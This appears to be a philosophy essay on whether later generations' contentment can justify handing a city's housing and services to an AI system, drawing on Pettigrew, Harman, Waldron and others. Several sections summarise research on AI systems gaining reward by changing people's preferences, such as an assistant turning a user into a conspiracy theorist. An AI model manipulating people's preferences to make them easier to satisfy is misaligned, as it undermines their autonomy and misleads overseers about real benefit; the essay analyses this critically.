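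The wording would matter as much as the timing. The question "Would you accept an AI system deciding who gets social housing?" does not mention who sets the rules or whether anyone can change them. A young person might say yes because she assumes the council could always switch the system off, or because she distrusts housing officers and would accept almost any alternative. A better poll would randomly split respondents, telling half that the council could reverse the system and half that it could not. It would also ask everyone how much they trusted human officials. If the young accepted both systems equally and trusted officials as much as their elders did, that would be some evidence that they cared less about human control itself.

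Even a well-designed poll in 2026 could not reach the successor generation, since its 20-year-old respondents were already about 16 when ChatGPT appeared. If their city holds a referendum on a handover in the next few decades, they will be among the voters. Their answers are therefore better evidence of whether a founding generation would agree to a handover than of whether its grandchildren would miss what it gave up.

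## By whose preferences the change should be judged

The two generations could disagree about whether the handover was a change for the better, so even a perfect survey of both would not settle the question. As an invented example, suppose each generation scores the two ways of running the city out of 10.

| | Human-run institutions | AI-run institutions | Effect of the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
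| Ruth's generation | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Nadia's generation | 4 | 7 | +3 |

Ruth's generation voted for the handover expecting the council to stay in charge, so its score of 5 is for the city as it turned out, not the city it expected. The handover was a loss of 3 points by that generation's scores and a gain of 3 by those of Nadia's generation. Elster found a similar reversal in Britain before and after industrialization.

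Comparing how satisfied each generation is with the world it grew up in works only if both generations use the same scale. If they do, satisfaction fell slightly, from 8 before the handover to 7 after it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a draft of his 2019 book, the philosopher Pettigrew (2018) likens ignoring this problem to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit. Doubling the scores of Nadia's generation, to 8 and 14, would represent its preferences equally well, but satisfaction would then seem to have risen from the older generation's 8 to 14. If we instead gave each generation's favourite option a 1 and its least favourite a 0, each generation would score its own world at 1, and the comparison would be a tie.

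### Siding with one generation

If only the preferences of Ruth's generation count, the handover was a mistake, whatever anyone comes to think later. Under this rule, nobody can justify a bad decision by changing people's minds afterwards. But suppose the same four scores were about women's suffrage, so that a population rates male-only voting at 8 and equal voting at 5, and its grandchildren rate them at 4 and 7. The rule would side with the grandparents, and few people today would agree.

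Carroll, Foote and colleagues make the same point about the mathematical examples in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Telling a different story about the same mathematics can make an objectionable influence look desirable. Judging the influence therefore requires some information about what changed and how, in addition to the four numbers.

If only the later preferences count, the handover was a gain of 3, but the handover produced those preferences. Nudges, which are small changes to how someone presents a choice, raise the same problem. One test of a nudge is whether the person approves of it afterwards. Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's objection that this test often gives the wrong answer when the nudge changes the person's values, because she may approve only as a result of the change.

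Later preferences also depend on which decision is made, so there is no single set to consult. Without the handover, Nadia's contemporaries would presumably have grown up scoring human-run institutions at 8 and AI-run ones at 5, as Ruth does. The grandchildren would then have been glad of whichever decision was made.

Pettigrew's example of Deborah shows why such gladness can be a poor guide. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and won't wish she had had a different one, but she still has a strong reason to wait.

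### Changes that both generations accept

Requiring both generations to approve a change would protect whichever arrangement is already in place. The handover would fail this test, because it takes Ruth's generation from 8 to 5. A proposal in Nadia's time to restore human control would also fail, because it would take her generation from 7 to 4.

It is more useful for improving a proposal than for vetoing one. Suppose the city had first considered a plan in which the AI system runs the services, but officers still decide a sample of cases and the council has real power to change the rules. Ruth's generation scores human-run institutions at 8, and Nadia's scores them at 4. If they would score this plan at 9 and 6, both would prefer it. But once Nadia's generation has the fully AI-run city, which it scores at 7, switching to the plan would be a loss of 1 by its scores.

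### Weighting the two

Pettigrew suggests that someone whose values may change should treat her past, present and future selves as a group, and choose by a weighted average of their values. His example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. At present she scores the police at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more and score the job at 10. If she chooses conservation, she will go on scoring it at 5. Let α be the weight she gives to her present self, with the rest going to her future self. The police job is better if

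3α + 10(1 − α) > 5,

which holds when α is below 5/7.

One way to apply this to the city is to have both generations in the table score both arrangements. If Ruth's generation has weight *w*, human-run institutions get 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) and AI-run ones get 5*w* + 7(1 − *w*). These are equal when *w* is one half, so the result depends entirely on which generation counts for more.

Pettigrew's method instead scores each outcome by the values people would have in that outcome. Without the handover, the later generation would share Ruth's values, so human-run institutions score 8 whatever the weights. AI-run institutions score at most 7, so the handover never wins. But if Nadia's generation adapted enough to score the AI-run city at 10, the handover would win whenever *w* was below two-fifths. The calculation would be the same whether the score rose because the housing got better or because residents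 had learned to ask for less.

The result can also depend on how finely one describes the options. Pettigrew considers whether to adopt a child called Sophie. Not adopting is worth 1. Adopting is worth 2 if he treats it as a single outcome, but 0 if he distinguishes between Sophie turning out to be an introvert and an extrovert, because his values would change as he learned which she was. He solves this by describing the options in enough detail to cover everything any of the selves cares about. For the city, "AI-run housing" would be too vague, since Ruth cares whether the council can reverse the arrangement, even if Nadia doesn't.

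#### Different people instead of one changing person

Aneri can accept a frustrating first year in the police because she will enjoy the later ones herself. In the city, Ruth's generation bears the loss and Nadia's gets the gain, which does not compensate Ruth. Aneri may also neglect her pension, since only she would suffer for it, but Ruth's generation may not neglect Nadia's interests in the same way, because it is choosing for people who had no vote.

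Another difference is that if Ruth's own scores moved from 8 and 5 to 4 and 7, she would at least have lived under both arrangements, whereas Nadia has lived under only one.

Numbers also matter more between generations. If Ruth's generation and three successor generations have equal weight, *w* is a quarter. If all four score both arrangements as in the table, AI-run institutions win 6.5 to 5. Successors whose preferences the handover created would then outvote the people who lost something by it, and the margin would grow with each further generation.

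### When an AI system's own actions change the preferences

In the cases so far, preferences changed as a side effect of a human decision. Carroll and colleagues asked what happens when an AI system can change people's preferences while trying to satisfy them. Engineers often model an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. In each state, the system takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward from a fixed function. Its goal is to maximize total reward.

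Carroll and colleagues' version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The probability of the next state *s* and the next state of mind depends on the current ones and on the system's action *a*:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

The reward function R_θ also depends on θ, so the same person can score the same event differently at different times. "Maximize the reward" has no definite meaning until someone chooses which θ to score with. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best under every θ that could arise. The city, with its scores of 8, 5, 4 and 7, is such a case.

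Their example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first exposure and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each exposure, the total returns to zero after the second and is positive from the third. The system therefore has an incentive to change Bob, even though he initially didn't want it to. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases in which preferences can change only once and irreversibly. If the person's long-run average reward after the change would exceed the best average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

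With the original numbers, the city offers no such incentive, since 7 is less than 8. Suppose instead that Nadia's generation would score the AI-run city at 9, and that residents take ten years to acquire its preferences. For the first ten years, the yearly score is 3 points lower than it would have been without the handover. After that it is 1 point higher, so the gains make up for the losses 40 years after the handover. If a system could reach the score of 9 by making people easier to please, it would have as much reason to do that as to improve the housing.

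#### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might choose. The table applies them to the city, assuming that without a handover people would keep Ruth's preferences, and that the system plans over a long period unless the objective rules this out.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Handover if successors score it 7 | Handover if successors score it 9 | Main weakness |
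|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those people have at each moment | No | Yes | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those people have at the end, applied to everything that happened | No | Yes | The same, and ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those people have at the start | No | No | Can lock those preferences in |
| Natural shifts reward | Those people would have had without the AI system | No | No | Gives no credit for better preferences that the AI system helps people to form |
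| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | No | No | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those people have now, looking one step ahead | No | No | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | All those people could come to have, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | No | No | May allow only inaction |

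Only real-time reward and final reward switch to favouring the handover when the 7 becomes a 9. Both are close to methods that developers already use. Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to recommender systems that learn from clicks, and final reward to the usual way of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. But Sharma and colleagues' test of a preference model suggests that a theoretical incentive need not have a large effect.

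Planning over a shorter period does not reliably solve the problem. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because clickbait gets a click today and loses the reader's trust later. A system that plans further ahead can account for that loss, but it also has time to influence the reader in slower ways.

Using the initial preferences seems safer, since the system gains nothing by changing the standard it has to meet, but the person may later reject those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, and an AI system encourages him to become one. He does, hates it, and scores each period of his new life at −10. The system keeps encouraging him because only his original ambition counts.

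The starting date matters too. If the city adopted this objective in Nadia's time, the initial preferences would be hers. The system would then have a reason to steer residents back to indifference whenever they began to want a say.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows everyone's preferences and how they will change. They still find no objective that avoids both undesirable influence and excessive caution, so better data alone would not solve the problem. Their examples are deliberately simple and concern one person at a time. They suggest the same model could describe a whole society's changing values, but leave that to others.

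### Rules for how preferences may change

Later work has tried to restrict how an AI system may change people, so that less depends on choosing one set of preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on Carroll's model but criticize ParetoUD because inaction always satisfies it. They consider influence on preferences unavoidable and propose five limits:

- *Inner coherence.* The system should not set people's immediate wants against their longer-term commitments. Ruth's wish for quick decisions might conflict with her belief that people should be able to remove whoever makes the rules.
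- *Reflective endorsement.* People should approve of what happened when they look back on it with the preferences they have at the end. Nadia's generation does approve, so the handover passes.
- *Bounded influence.* People's preferences should not move too far or too fast from those they would have developed under some baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity.* The system should not worsen factual errors that shape people's preferences. It would fail if it led Nadia to believe that councillors had never changed the rules.
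- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less certain the system is about what people want, the more it should keep their options open. A council that can no longer reverse anything has lost an important one.

The limit on influence could catch a change too slow for residents to notice. Suppose we measure preferences by subtracting the score for AI-run institutions from the score for human-run ones, and Ruth's generation gets +3 while Nadia's gets −3. If this 6-point gap opens evenly over 30 years, it widens by only 0.2 points a year. But Kanwal and Tran add up the gap over all the years so far. After *n* years the total is 0.1 × *n*(*n* + 1), so it would exceed a hypothetical limit of 50 in year 22.

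Applying this limit requires knowing what residents would have wanted in year 22 without the system. A neighbouring city that still ran its own services might provide an estimate. The limit would also have counted against women's suffrage if an AI system had helped bring it about. Kanwal and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or other harm. They describe their proposal as a starting point and leave its measures, its budgets and the case of many interacting people for later work.

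Whether a change should count may depend on what caused it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses whether an AI system should follow people's earlier moral preferences, their later ones or a combination. A designer might accept a change that came from careful thought but ignore one that happened because people stopped considering all the information. To tell these apart, the designer has to understand why the preferences changed.

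Ruth and Nadia disagree about housing, but they could agree about how their preferences should form. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people have preferences about this too. For example, Ruth and Nadia might both object to anyone keeping them ignorant to make them content, which would give them a shared standard for judging how the change came about. But Franklin and colleagues warn that the usual conditions for trustworthy preferences, such as full information and calm reflection, are themselves a matter of preference. Some people think their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

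### A standard that does not depend on preferences

One could also set all four scores aside. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that AI systems can become very good at satisfying wants they helped to create, so satisfied preferences are an unreliable measure of how well people are doing. Ruan instead defines an institution's value as what it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it and accounting for how the benefits are distributed. By this standard, a rise from 7 to 9 would not count as a benefit if residents had only learned to want less.

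Ruan also holds that gains in one area cannot make up for losses that cross a critical threshold in another. If residents' political agency fell below such a threshold, no improvement in the housing list would compensate. This rule gives a clear answer in Nadia's case, but only once someone has set the threshold. Ruan leaves that choice to a legitimate decision procedure, and applying Nussbaum's list of capabilities would require a similar decision about how much political control is enough.

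The people who make this decision have preferences too. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) uses the term "welfare selector" for a rule that picks which of several possible sets of preferences counts as a measure of welfare. The rule must stay stable even if institutions can manipulate the context that shapes people's preferences. If Ruth's generation picks the preferences or sets the threshold, Nadia can reasonably ask why Ruth's upbringing should be the one that counts.

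### Whether the founders' preferences are adapted too

Ruth grew up with elected councils, and her parents, teachers and newspapers taught her to value them. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argues that early living conditions shape people's core values. Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln found that people support democracy more the longer they have lived under it. If Nadia's contentment is weak evidence because she would probably have been content under bad rules too, so is Ruth's attachment to control if she would have felt it whether or not control was worth having.

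An institution can also change the standards by which people judge it, a process philosophers of technology call technomoral change. Kanwal and Tran describe how tools influence what people want by directing their attention to some features of a situation and making some actions easier than others. When every housing decision took months, Ruth may have judged the office by whether an officer listened to her. Once a system answers within days, speed becomes the obvious measure, and a human-run office does badly on it. That could help explain why Nadia's generation scores human-run institutions at only 4. But Ruth's standards aren't neutral either, because her experience of the old office taught her to expect a hearing.

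In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) describe a study of Californian electricity customers that shows how strongly people can favour what they have. Researchers asked two groups, one with a much more reliable supply than the other, to choose among six combinations of reliability and price.

| Customers | Chose what they already had | Chose what the other group had |
|---|---|---|
| With a reliable supply | 60.2% | 5.7% |
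| With an unreliable supply | 58.3% | 5.8% |

The groups may have had different needs, so this does not prove bias. But anyone who polled only one group would have been misled about which service people prefer.

#### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose a way to detect such a bias. If someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad overall, we can ask her whether changing it in the opposite direction would be bad too. If she says yes, she has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. They reason that a quantity usually has few levels from which every small change makes things worse, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one of them. If she has no good explanation, we have reason to suspect that she prefers the present level only because it is the present one.

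Ruth objects to having less human control. She could also have more of it, for instance if residents voted on who got each flat, or if councillors could overrule doctors on who gets a hospital bed. If she thinks that would be worse too, she has to say why the amount of control she grew up with happens to be about right. Bostrom and Ord consider four kinds of answer to their test, which Ruth could adapt:

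- *The present level is the result of adaptation.* Councils have survived a long process of trial and error. But they developed before AI systems existed, and what helps an institution to survive is not always what is best for people.
- *Changing would be too costly.* Bostrom and Ord reply that people tend to exaggerate such costs, which arise once, while the benefits can be permanent.
- *Changing would be too risky.* This works only if the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit, since surprises can also be good.
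- *We owe more to people who exist already.* Ruth might say that the council should put its present residents before people who may never be born. But present residents also want flats.

Bostrom and Ord add a second test to account for the drawbacks of change itself. They are defending the use of technology to raise human intelligence, so they imagine a poison in the water supply that lowers it and a permanent therapy that makes up the loss. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which would leave everyone more intelligent than before. Nobody would add more poison to prevent this, so it is hard to argue that higher intelligence would be bad.

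Ruth could try something similar by imagining that she lives in a city that AI systems have run well for a century, and that a fault is about to return control of its housing to human officers. If she would pay to repair the system in the imagined city but vote against installing it in her real one, she may just be attached to whatever exists.

Bostrom and Ord do not claim that favouring the status quo is always a mistake. They also say their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best level. The test is therefore a stronger challenge to someone who opposes letting an AI system manage one waiting list than to someone who opposes giving up all control over three services.

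#### The best reply

Ruth's best reply is to accept that her upbringing shaped her preference and argue that people who keep control can still correct their mistakes, including a mistaken attachment to control. If her generation is wrong to keep control, Nadia's can still hand the services over, but if it is wrong to give up control, Nadia's may have no way to take it back.

Suppose that people who had tried both arrangements would be equally likely to favour either one, and that living under the wrong one loses 3 points a year. Over 50 years, an irreversible handover has an expected loss of 0.5 × 3 × 50 = 75 points. If people can reverse the handover, and would take ten years to discover and correct a mistake, the expected loss is 0.5 × 3 × 10 = 15 points. Keeping the handover reversible is then worthwhile if the losses from officers' salaries and slower decisions total no more than 60 points,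 or 1.2 a year.

This argument doesn't use Ruth's 8 or Nadia's 7. Like any argument that justifies control by its results, it assumes that residents would notice mistakes. It also assumes that people should be able to change their minds, which Ruth's upbringing may also have taught her. But someone who gives up that ability cannot act if she later discovers that giving it up was a mistake.

The argument supports delegation that people can reverse, but it gives no special reason to keep the old housing office. If Nadia's generation had real control, tried both arrangements and chose the AI system, Ruth could not use this argument to object.

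## Whether later contentment can justify the earlier decision

If Nadia's generation tried both arrangements and chose the AI system, the city would have a good reason to keep the system. That would not show that Ruth's generation was right to hand housing over fifty years earlier. Someone who defends the handover by pointing to its contented heirs could be making any of three claims:

- *The founders acted rightly.* This depends on what they could have known and what they were entitled to decide.
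- *The handover turned out well.* This depends on what happened afterwards, compared with what would have happened otherwise.
- *The institutions have rightful authority now.* This depends on how they stand towards the people who live under them today.

A council could choose a system on excellent evidence and be unlucky, so that the first claim is true and the second false. It could also rig the referendum and get a system that works well. Suppose the residents discover the fraud fifty years later. They hold an honest referendum, with trained housing officers ready to take over if they reject the system, and they vote to keep it. The system now has an authority it lacked before, although the first vote is still a fraud. Later acceptance can therefore support the third claim without the first. Nadia's contentment is a much weaker kind of acceptance than this second referendum, and how much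 weaker depends on what she knows and what she could do about it.

### Consent after the event

Philosophers of paternalism have asked whether consent given afterwards can justify interfering with someone. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, defines a paternalistic act as coercive interference with someone mainly for the sake of her own welfare, and bases its justification on the person's actual consent. Under Carter's condition, which Van De Veer (1979) quotes in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, the person may consent beforehand, consent afterwards, or be disposed to consent once someone asks her or gives her a relevant piece of information. John Stuart Mill's example of the unsafe bridge fits this condition well. An officer who has no time to explain grabs a man who is about to step onto the bridge, and the man doesn't mind once he hears that it is unsafe.

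In her master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), Carter held that later consent does not justify an interference if someone obtained it by "warping" the person's preferences, or if it rests on missing information or a logical error. A defender of the handover who relied on Nadia's later consent would have to show that it has none of these defects.

*A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang 2009) gives the most detailed defence of the idea. Chwang separates consent from gratitude. If a prankster throws your bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled inside, you may be glad of what happened and still demand that he pay for the bag. Consenting afterwards means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to complain or be compensated. Chwang adds in a note that having no attitude at all is different from not minding. Nadia has never thought about who sets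 the housing rules, so on this account she has not yet consented. Someone would have to tell her what the council used to do, and she would have to say that she didn't mind.

Even if she did say so, this might not help the founders. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin described parental paternalism as a wager that the child will come to see the parents' restrictions as wise, and critics have objected that the child might die before she could agree. Chwang replies that we can judge an act either by its actual outcome or by what the person acting could reasonably expect, as long as we treat earlier and later consent alike. By the first standard, Ruth's generation acted permissibly only if its successors really do consent. The second depends on what Ruth could foresee on the day of the vote, so Nadia's actual attitude is irrelevant. But Ruth expected the council to stay in charge. She may have had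 good reason to think that her successors would accept a system they could switch off, but she had never considered whether they would accept one they couldn't.

Another limit is that people can waive only their own complaints. Nadia can give up hers, but not that of a neighbour who objects, or of an older resident who voted against the handover and never changed his mind. An institution that governs everyone would need something closer to general consent than paternalism towards one person does.

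Later approval is not always necessary to justify a decision, either. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* points out that the rescue would not become wrong just because the man on the bridge condemned his rescuer. The founders could likewise have acted well even if Nadia's generation resented them for it. Whether they did depends mostly on what they knew and whether they had the right to decide, and little on the attitudes of people born later.

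### When circumstances overtake an injustice

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron offers a way to support the third claim that doesn't depend on anyone's consent. *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (Waldron, 2004) restates his 1992 argument that an injustice can stop being one when circumstances change. He imagines several groups on a plain, each with its own waterhole. One group, out of greed, unjustly forces its way into a neighbour's waterhole and insists on sharing it. Then a drought dries up every other waterhole in the area. The intruders now need the water to live, and justice requires the owners to share it. The invasion was still wrong, and the intruders may owe compensation for it, but their presence at the waterhole is no longer unjust.

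In a second version, the invasion helps create the need. If the intruders had stayed home, they could have reached another waterhole further west when their own dried up, but the journey is too long from where they are now. Waldron adds that many of their infant children would die on the way. The children did nothing wrong and are in this position only because of what their parents did. Waldron concludes that facts established by an injustice can later help make its results just.

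Waldron's real-world example is New Zealand. The Crown bought most of the South Island, about 34 million acres, from the Ngai Tahu for just over £14,750, and a tribunal later found that the Crown had acted unconscionably. Waldron accepts that such wrongs occurred. But the country's population is now about twenty times what it was in 1840 and most people live in cities, so he finds it hard to believe that justice requires the same distribution of land as it did then.

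Nadia's position is similar to that of the infants, because she depends on an arrangement that other people made before she was born. If the council switched the system off next month, nobody could allocate the flats or pay the benefits, and families who had no part in the original decision would suffer. That is a good reason to leave the system in charge for now, even if the founders had no right to install it.

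Her contentment plays no part in this argument, though. The infants would be just as entitled to the water if they were miserable. Waldron insists that the passage of time is not enough to supersede an injustice, and that only changes which a theory of justice treats as relevant can do so. Anyone who thinks contentment can supersede an injustice would need to explain why it is such a change. One possible reason is that contented people make plans. *Legacies of Historical Injustice* mentions an argument by Daniel Loewe that the legitimate expectations of present citizens should take precedence over historical claims to the return of territory. Nadia may have chosen her job and her neighbourhood expecting her benefits to arrive on time. But human officers who paid punctually would meet that expectation too.

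Authority that comes from dependence is also temporary. Waldron says the owners must share with the intruders at least until it becomes practicable for the intruders to move elsewhere. In the city, that point would come when enough people had learned to run the housing list. A council that could train them but chose not to would be prolonging the emergency it used as its excuse.

Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, holds that Waldron shows only that supersession is possible in certain limited circumstances. *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* argues that new circumstances can defeat a claim to get the thing back, but not a claim to have the wrong repaired. If the founders wronged their successors by letting the council lose its power, Nadia's generation might still have a claim to the records, training and money that would make reopening the old housing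 office a real choice, even if it has no claim to have the office reopened at once.

### "They will be glad we did it"

Ruth's generation might have defended itself in advance by predicting that its grandchildren would be glad. People often reason this way. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) gives the example of choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works tonight, and concludes that she should work.

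Harman suggests that such reasoning may rest on a general principle that someone should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she will not then be worse informed or a worse judge of value. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs. If I know that I will believe something tomorrow on better evidence, I should probably believe it today.

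She rejects the principle for preferences because of a case much like Pettigrew's example of Deborah. A fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby. If she has one, she will be glad, and her gladness will be reasonable and will not depend on any mistake. Yet she should wait. Her later preference will be reasonable because she will love a particular child, but she does not love that child yet. The truth that beliefs aim at stays the same, whereas what it is reasonable to prefer changes as people's attachments change.

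Harman's other main case concerns parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby and are later glad, because they love the adult their child has become. She assumes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which Elizabeth Barnes and many deaf people would dispute. But the example of the fourteen-year-old is enough on its own to support her argument against the principle.

Harman argues that having the baby at fourteen would be a bad decision even if the girl would be glad whichever she chose. Nor does being more strongly glad of one choice make it the right one. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth would leave all of them considerably worse off. Mary will be intensely glad if she has the fifth child and mildly glad if she doesn't, because prudence does not arouse the same feelings as love. Mary still should not have the child.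 Similarly, if Nadia's generation turned out to be passionately attached to its system, while people in a neighbouring city were only moderately pleased with their council, that would not show that Ruth's generation had chosen well.

Harman treats later gladness as evidence that the earlier choice was right, though other facts can defeat that evidence. For example, she is glad to have worked on a paper because working was the better choice, so her gladness is a sign that she should have worked. She gives a partial list of the facts that can defeat such evidence: the gladness may be unreasonable, or it may come from misleading evidence, love for someone, or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

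All four could apply in the city. If Nadia is glad of the handover because her family got a dry flat in a fortnight, when a human-run office would have taken three years, her gladness is some evidence that the handover turned out well. It is not evidence if she is glad only because she believes a false claim that the old officers were all corrupt. The last item on Harman's list is the hardest for Nadia to detect in herself. Under a working council she might have become someone who went to meetings and argued about points systems, and she may find that woman so unlike herself that she can't wish to have been her. That feeling is natural, but it isn't evidence about which of the two would have had the better life.

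Harman's example of the army reserves is even closer to the founders' situation. A man who likes to challenge authority knows that the army would make him more respectful of it, and that he would then approve of the change. Harman thinks this prediction is not a good reason to enlist. If a founder expected life under the system to produce people who no longer wanted a say and were happy about it, that would be no better a reason to vote for the handover.

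### Lives that depend on the handover

Nadia is attached to more than the system's quick decisions. Her parents met because the system gave them flats on the same landing. She loves them, and later she will love her own children, and none of these attachments would exist if Ruth's generation had voted the other way.

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace argued in 2013 that people in this position cannot consistently regret the past on balance. Someone who affirms her life and the people in it is committed to affirming the events they depended on, even wrongful ones. But a wrong does not become right because someone now has reason to be glad of it. Many good lives depend on past wars and expulsions, and Wallace treats it as an uncomfortable fact about human attachment that the people living them cannot wholeheartedly wish those events had never happened. If he is right, a historian who asked Nadia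 whether she wished the handover had never happened would learn from a "no" that she valued her life, but she could still think the vote was a disgrace.

The philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem makes it difficult even to say that the handover did anything to Nadia, good or bad. Which child a couple has depends on exactly when they conceive. A system that decides where thousands of families live affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few decades a large share of the young would not have existed without it. If Nadia's life is worth living, the handover cannot have made her worse off, because she would not have existed otherwise. According to *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, David Heyd argues that appealing to groups does not avoid the problem. If he is right, we cannot avoid it by saying that the handover harmed the city's residents as a group, even though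 the group would have existed anyway.

This point helps defenders of the handover less than they might hope. If the handover cannot have made Nadia worse off, it cannot have made her better off in that sense either, so they cannot count her good life as a benefit to her. They would have to say that a world with Nadia and her contemporaries is better than one with the people who would have lived instead, and those people would presumably have been glad to exist too. The fourteen-year-old's child also could not have existed if the girl had waited, but that does not make it reasonable for her to have a child at fourteen.

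The non-identity problem also applies only to the original decision. Ruth and Callum were alive at the time of the vote, so the handover could make them better or worse off. Now that Nadia exists, the city's later decisions can do the same to her. If the council could recover its power over housing and fails to, it may be leaving her worse off than she could be. The problem therefore complicates any complaint she might make against Ruth's generation, but not a complaint against the people who govern her today.

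### Acceptance that an institution produces for itself

Nadia's acceptance might still make authority over her rightful. But the philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a limit on when acceptance counts, which he called the critical theory principle. If people accept a justification of power over them only because that same coercive power led them to accept it, their acceptance does not help to justify the power. For example, a regime that controls every school cannot use its pupils' loyalty to justify its power.

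People exercise power when they win an open dispute or keep an issue from coming up. The political theorist Steven Lukes added a third form, in which they influence what others want so that no grievance arises. This form leaves no dispute to observe. To show that someone has used it, one has to claim that people would otherwise have wanted something else, or that their interests differ from their wants. Either claim leads back to the disagreement about whose standard should be used to measure welfare.

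It is unclear whether Williams's principle applies to the city, because nobody there set out to make residents agree. The system can stop a benefit, and a court will enforce its decision about who must leave a flat, but it does not use this coercive power to make anyone approve. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* suggests that technical opacity could make policy impossible to contest even if nobody suppressed objections. It relies on theory and a simulation, so it shows at most that this is conceivable.

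How far the principle extends depends on the reason for it. If the reason is that wrongdoers should not benefit from their own manipulation, the principle would not apply to the city, since nobody manipulated anyone. Another reason is that people's acceptance of a power is not evidence that the power deserves it if the power would have produced that acceptance either way. This second reason does not depend on anyone's intentions, so it can apply even where there was no manipulation.

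Two imaginary cities help to separate these two reasons. In the first, the system's operator edits school lessons to praise the system. In the second, the lessons never mention that councillors once set the rules, because nobody thought to include it. Suppose the children of both cities grow up approving of the system equally and for the same reasons. The operator in the first city has done something wrong that nobody in the second has done. But an outsider judging whether the rules are good learns no more from the children's approval in the second city than in the first. The second reason therefore seems to better explain why produced acceptance doesn't count, and on that reading the principle covers institutions that nobody designed to win approval.

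Discounting approval because an institution shaped it may rule out all approval, since every lasting institution influences the people who grow up under it, and so does every parent. Chwang meets the same difficulty in defending later consent. Children raised in a cult never object to its restrictions, because they grow into them before they have a chance to, but the same is true of children with an ordinary upbringing. He thinks the difference lies in how the approval came about, and that brainwashing is illegitimate because it bypasses a person's reasoning. He leaves open how to sort the many cases in between. Colburn's test for covert influence, whether someone could keep her view after learning where it came from, would sort some of them. Another useful test is whether the institution would have produced the same approval even if it had been bad. A school that teaches its pupils to criticise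 schools has influenced them a great deal, but they are quite likely to notice if it is bad.

### What one contented resident shows

That last test is a matter of probabilities, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose an observer begins with even odds on whether the city's institutions are good. Nearly everyone raised under them would be content either way, 95% if they are good and 90% if they are bad. After meeting one contented resident, the observer should put the probability that they are good at

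0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51.

Suppose instead that the observer asks people who know about other arrangements and can realistically leave, and that nothing else distorts their answers. Of these people, 90% would be content under good institutions and 30% under bad ones.

| Who the observer asks | Content if institutions are good | Content if they are bad | Probability they are good after one person says she is content | After one person says she is not |
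|---|---|---|---|---|
| People raised under the institutions | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Informed people with a real exit | 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |

In the first row, a complaint is far more informative than praise. Discontent is rare under both kinds of institution, but twice as common under bad ones. If residents formed their opinions independently, it would take thirteen contented people to offset the evidence from one discontented person. A city that dismissed its few complainers as cranks would be ignoring its best evidence.

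Surveying more people would help only if the observer already knew how common contentment is under good and bad institutions, and nobody does. A survey of several thousand could in principle distinguish a city where 95% are content from one where 90% are, but not show which rates to expect under each kind of institution. To find out, researchers would have to measure contentment under many AI-run institutions that they already knew to be good or bad on other grounds. If the rate under bad institutions might just as well be 94%, a survey result of 94% would not show which kind a city has, however many people took part. Residents who went to the same schools and read the same forecasts also do not form their opinions independently, so a thousand of them may provide only as much evidence as a few people who do.

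### Four conditions for contentment to count

In this example, 30 of every 100 people would be content under bad institutions even in the best position to judge, perhaps because the bad rules never affect them. Another 60 say they are content for other reasons. Suppose 25 of these 60 know of no other arrangement, 15 know of one but have given up because they see no way to get it, 15 judge the institutions by standards they learned from those institutions, and 5 are unhappy but keep quiet. Each reason has a condition that would remove it. The next table adds these conditions one at a time and assumes that each also slightly reduces contentment under good institutions.

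| Conditions met | Content if good | Content if bad | Probability of good, after one contented answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Knowledge of the alternative | 93% | 65% | 59% |
| and a usable way back | 92% | 50% | 65% |
| and views formed independently | 91% | 35% | 72% |
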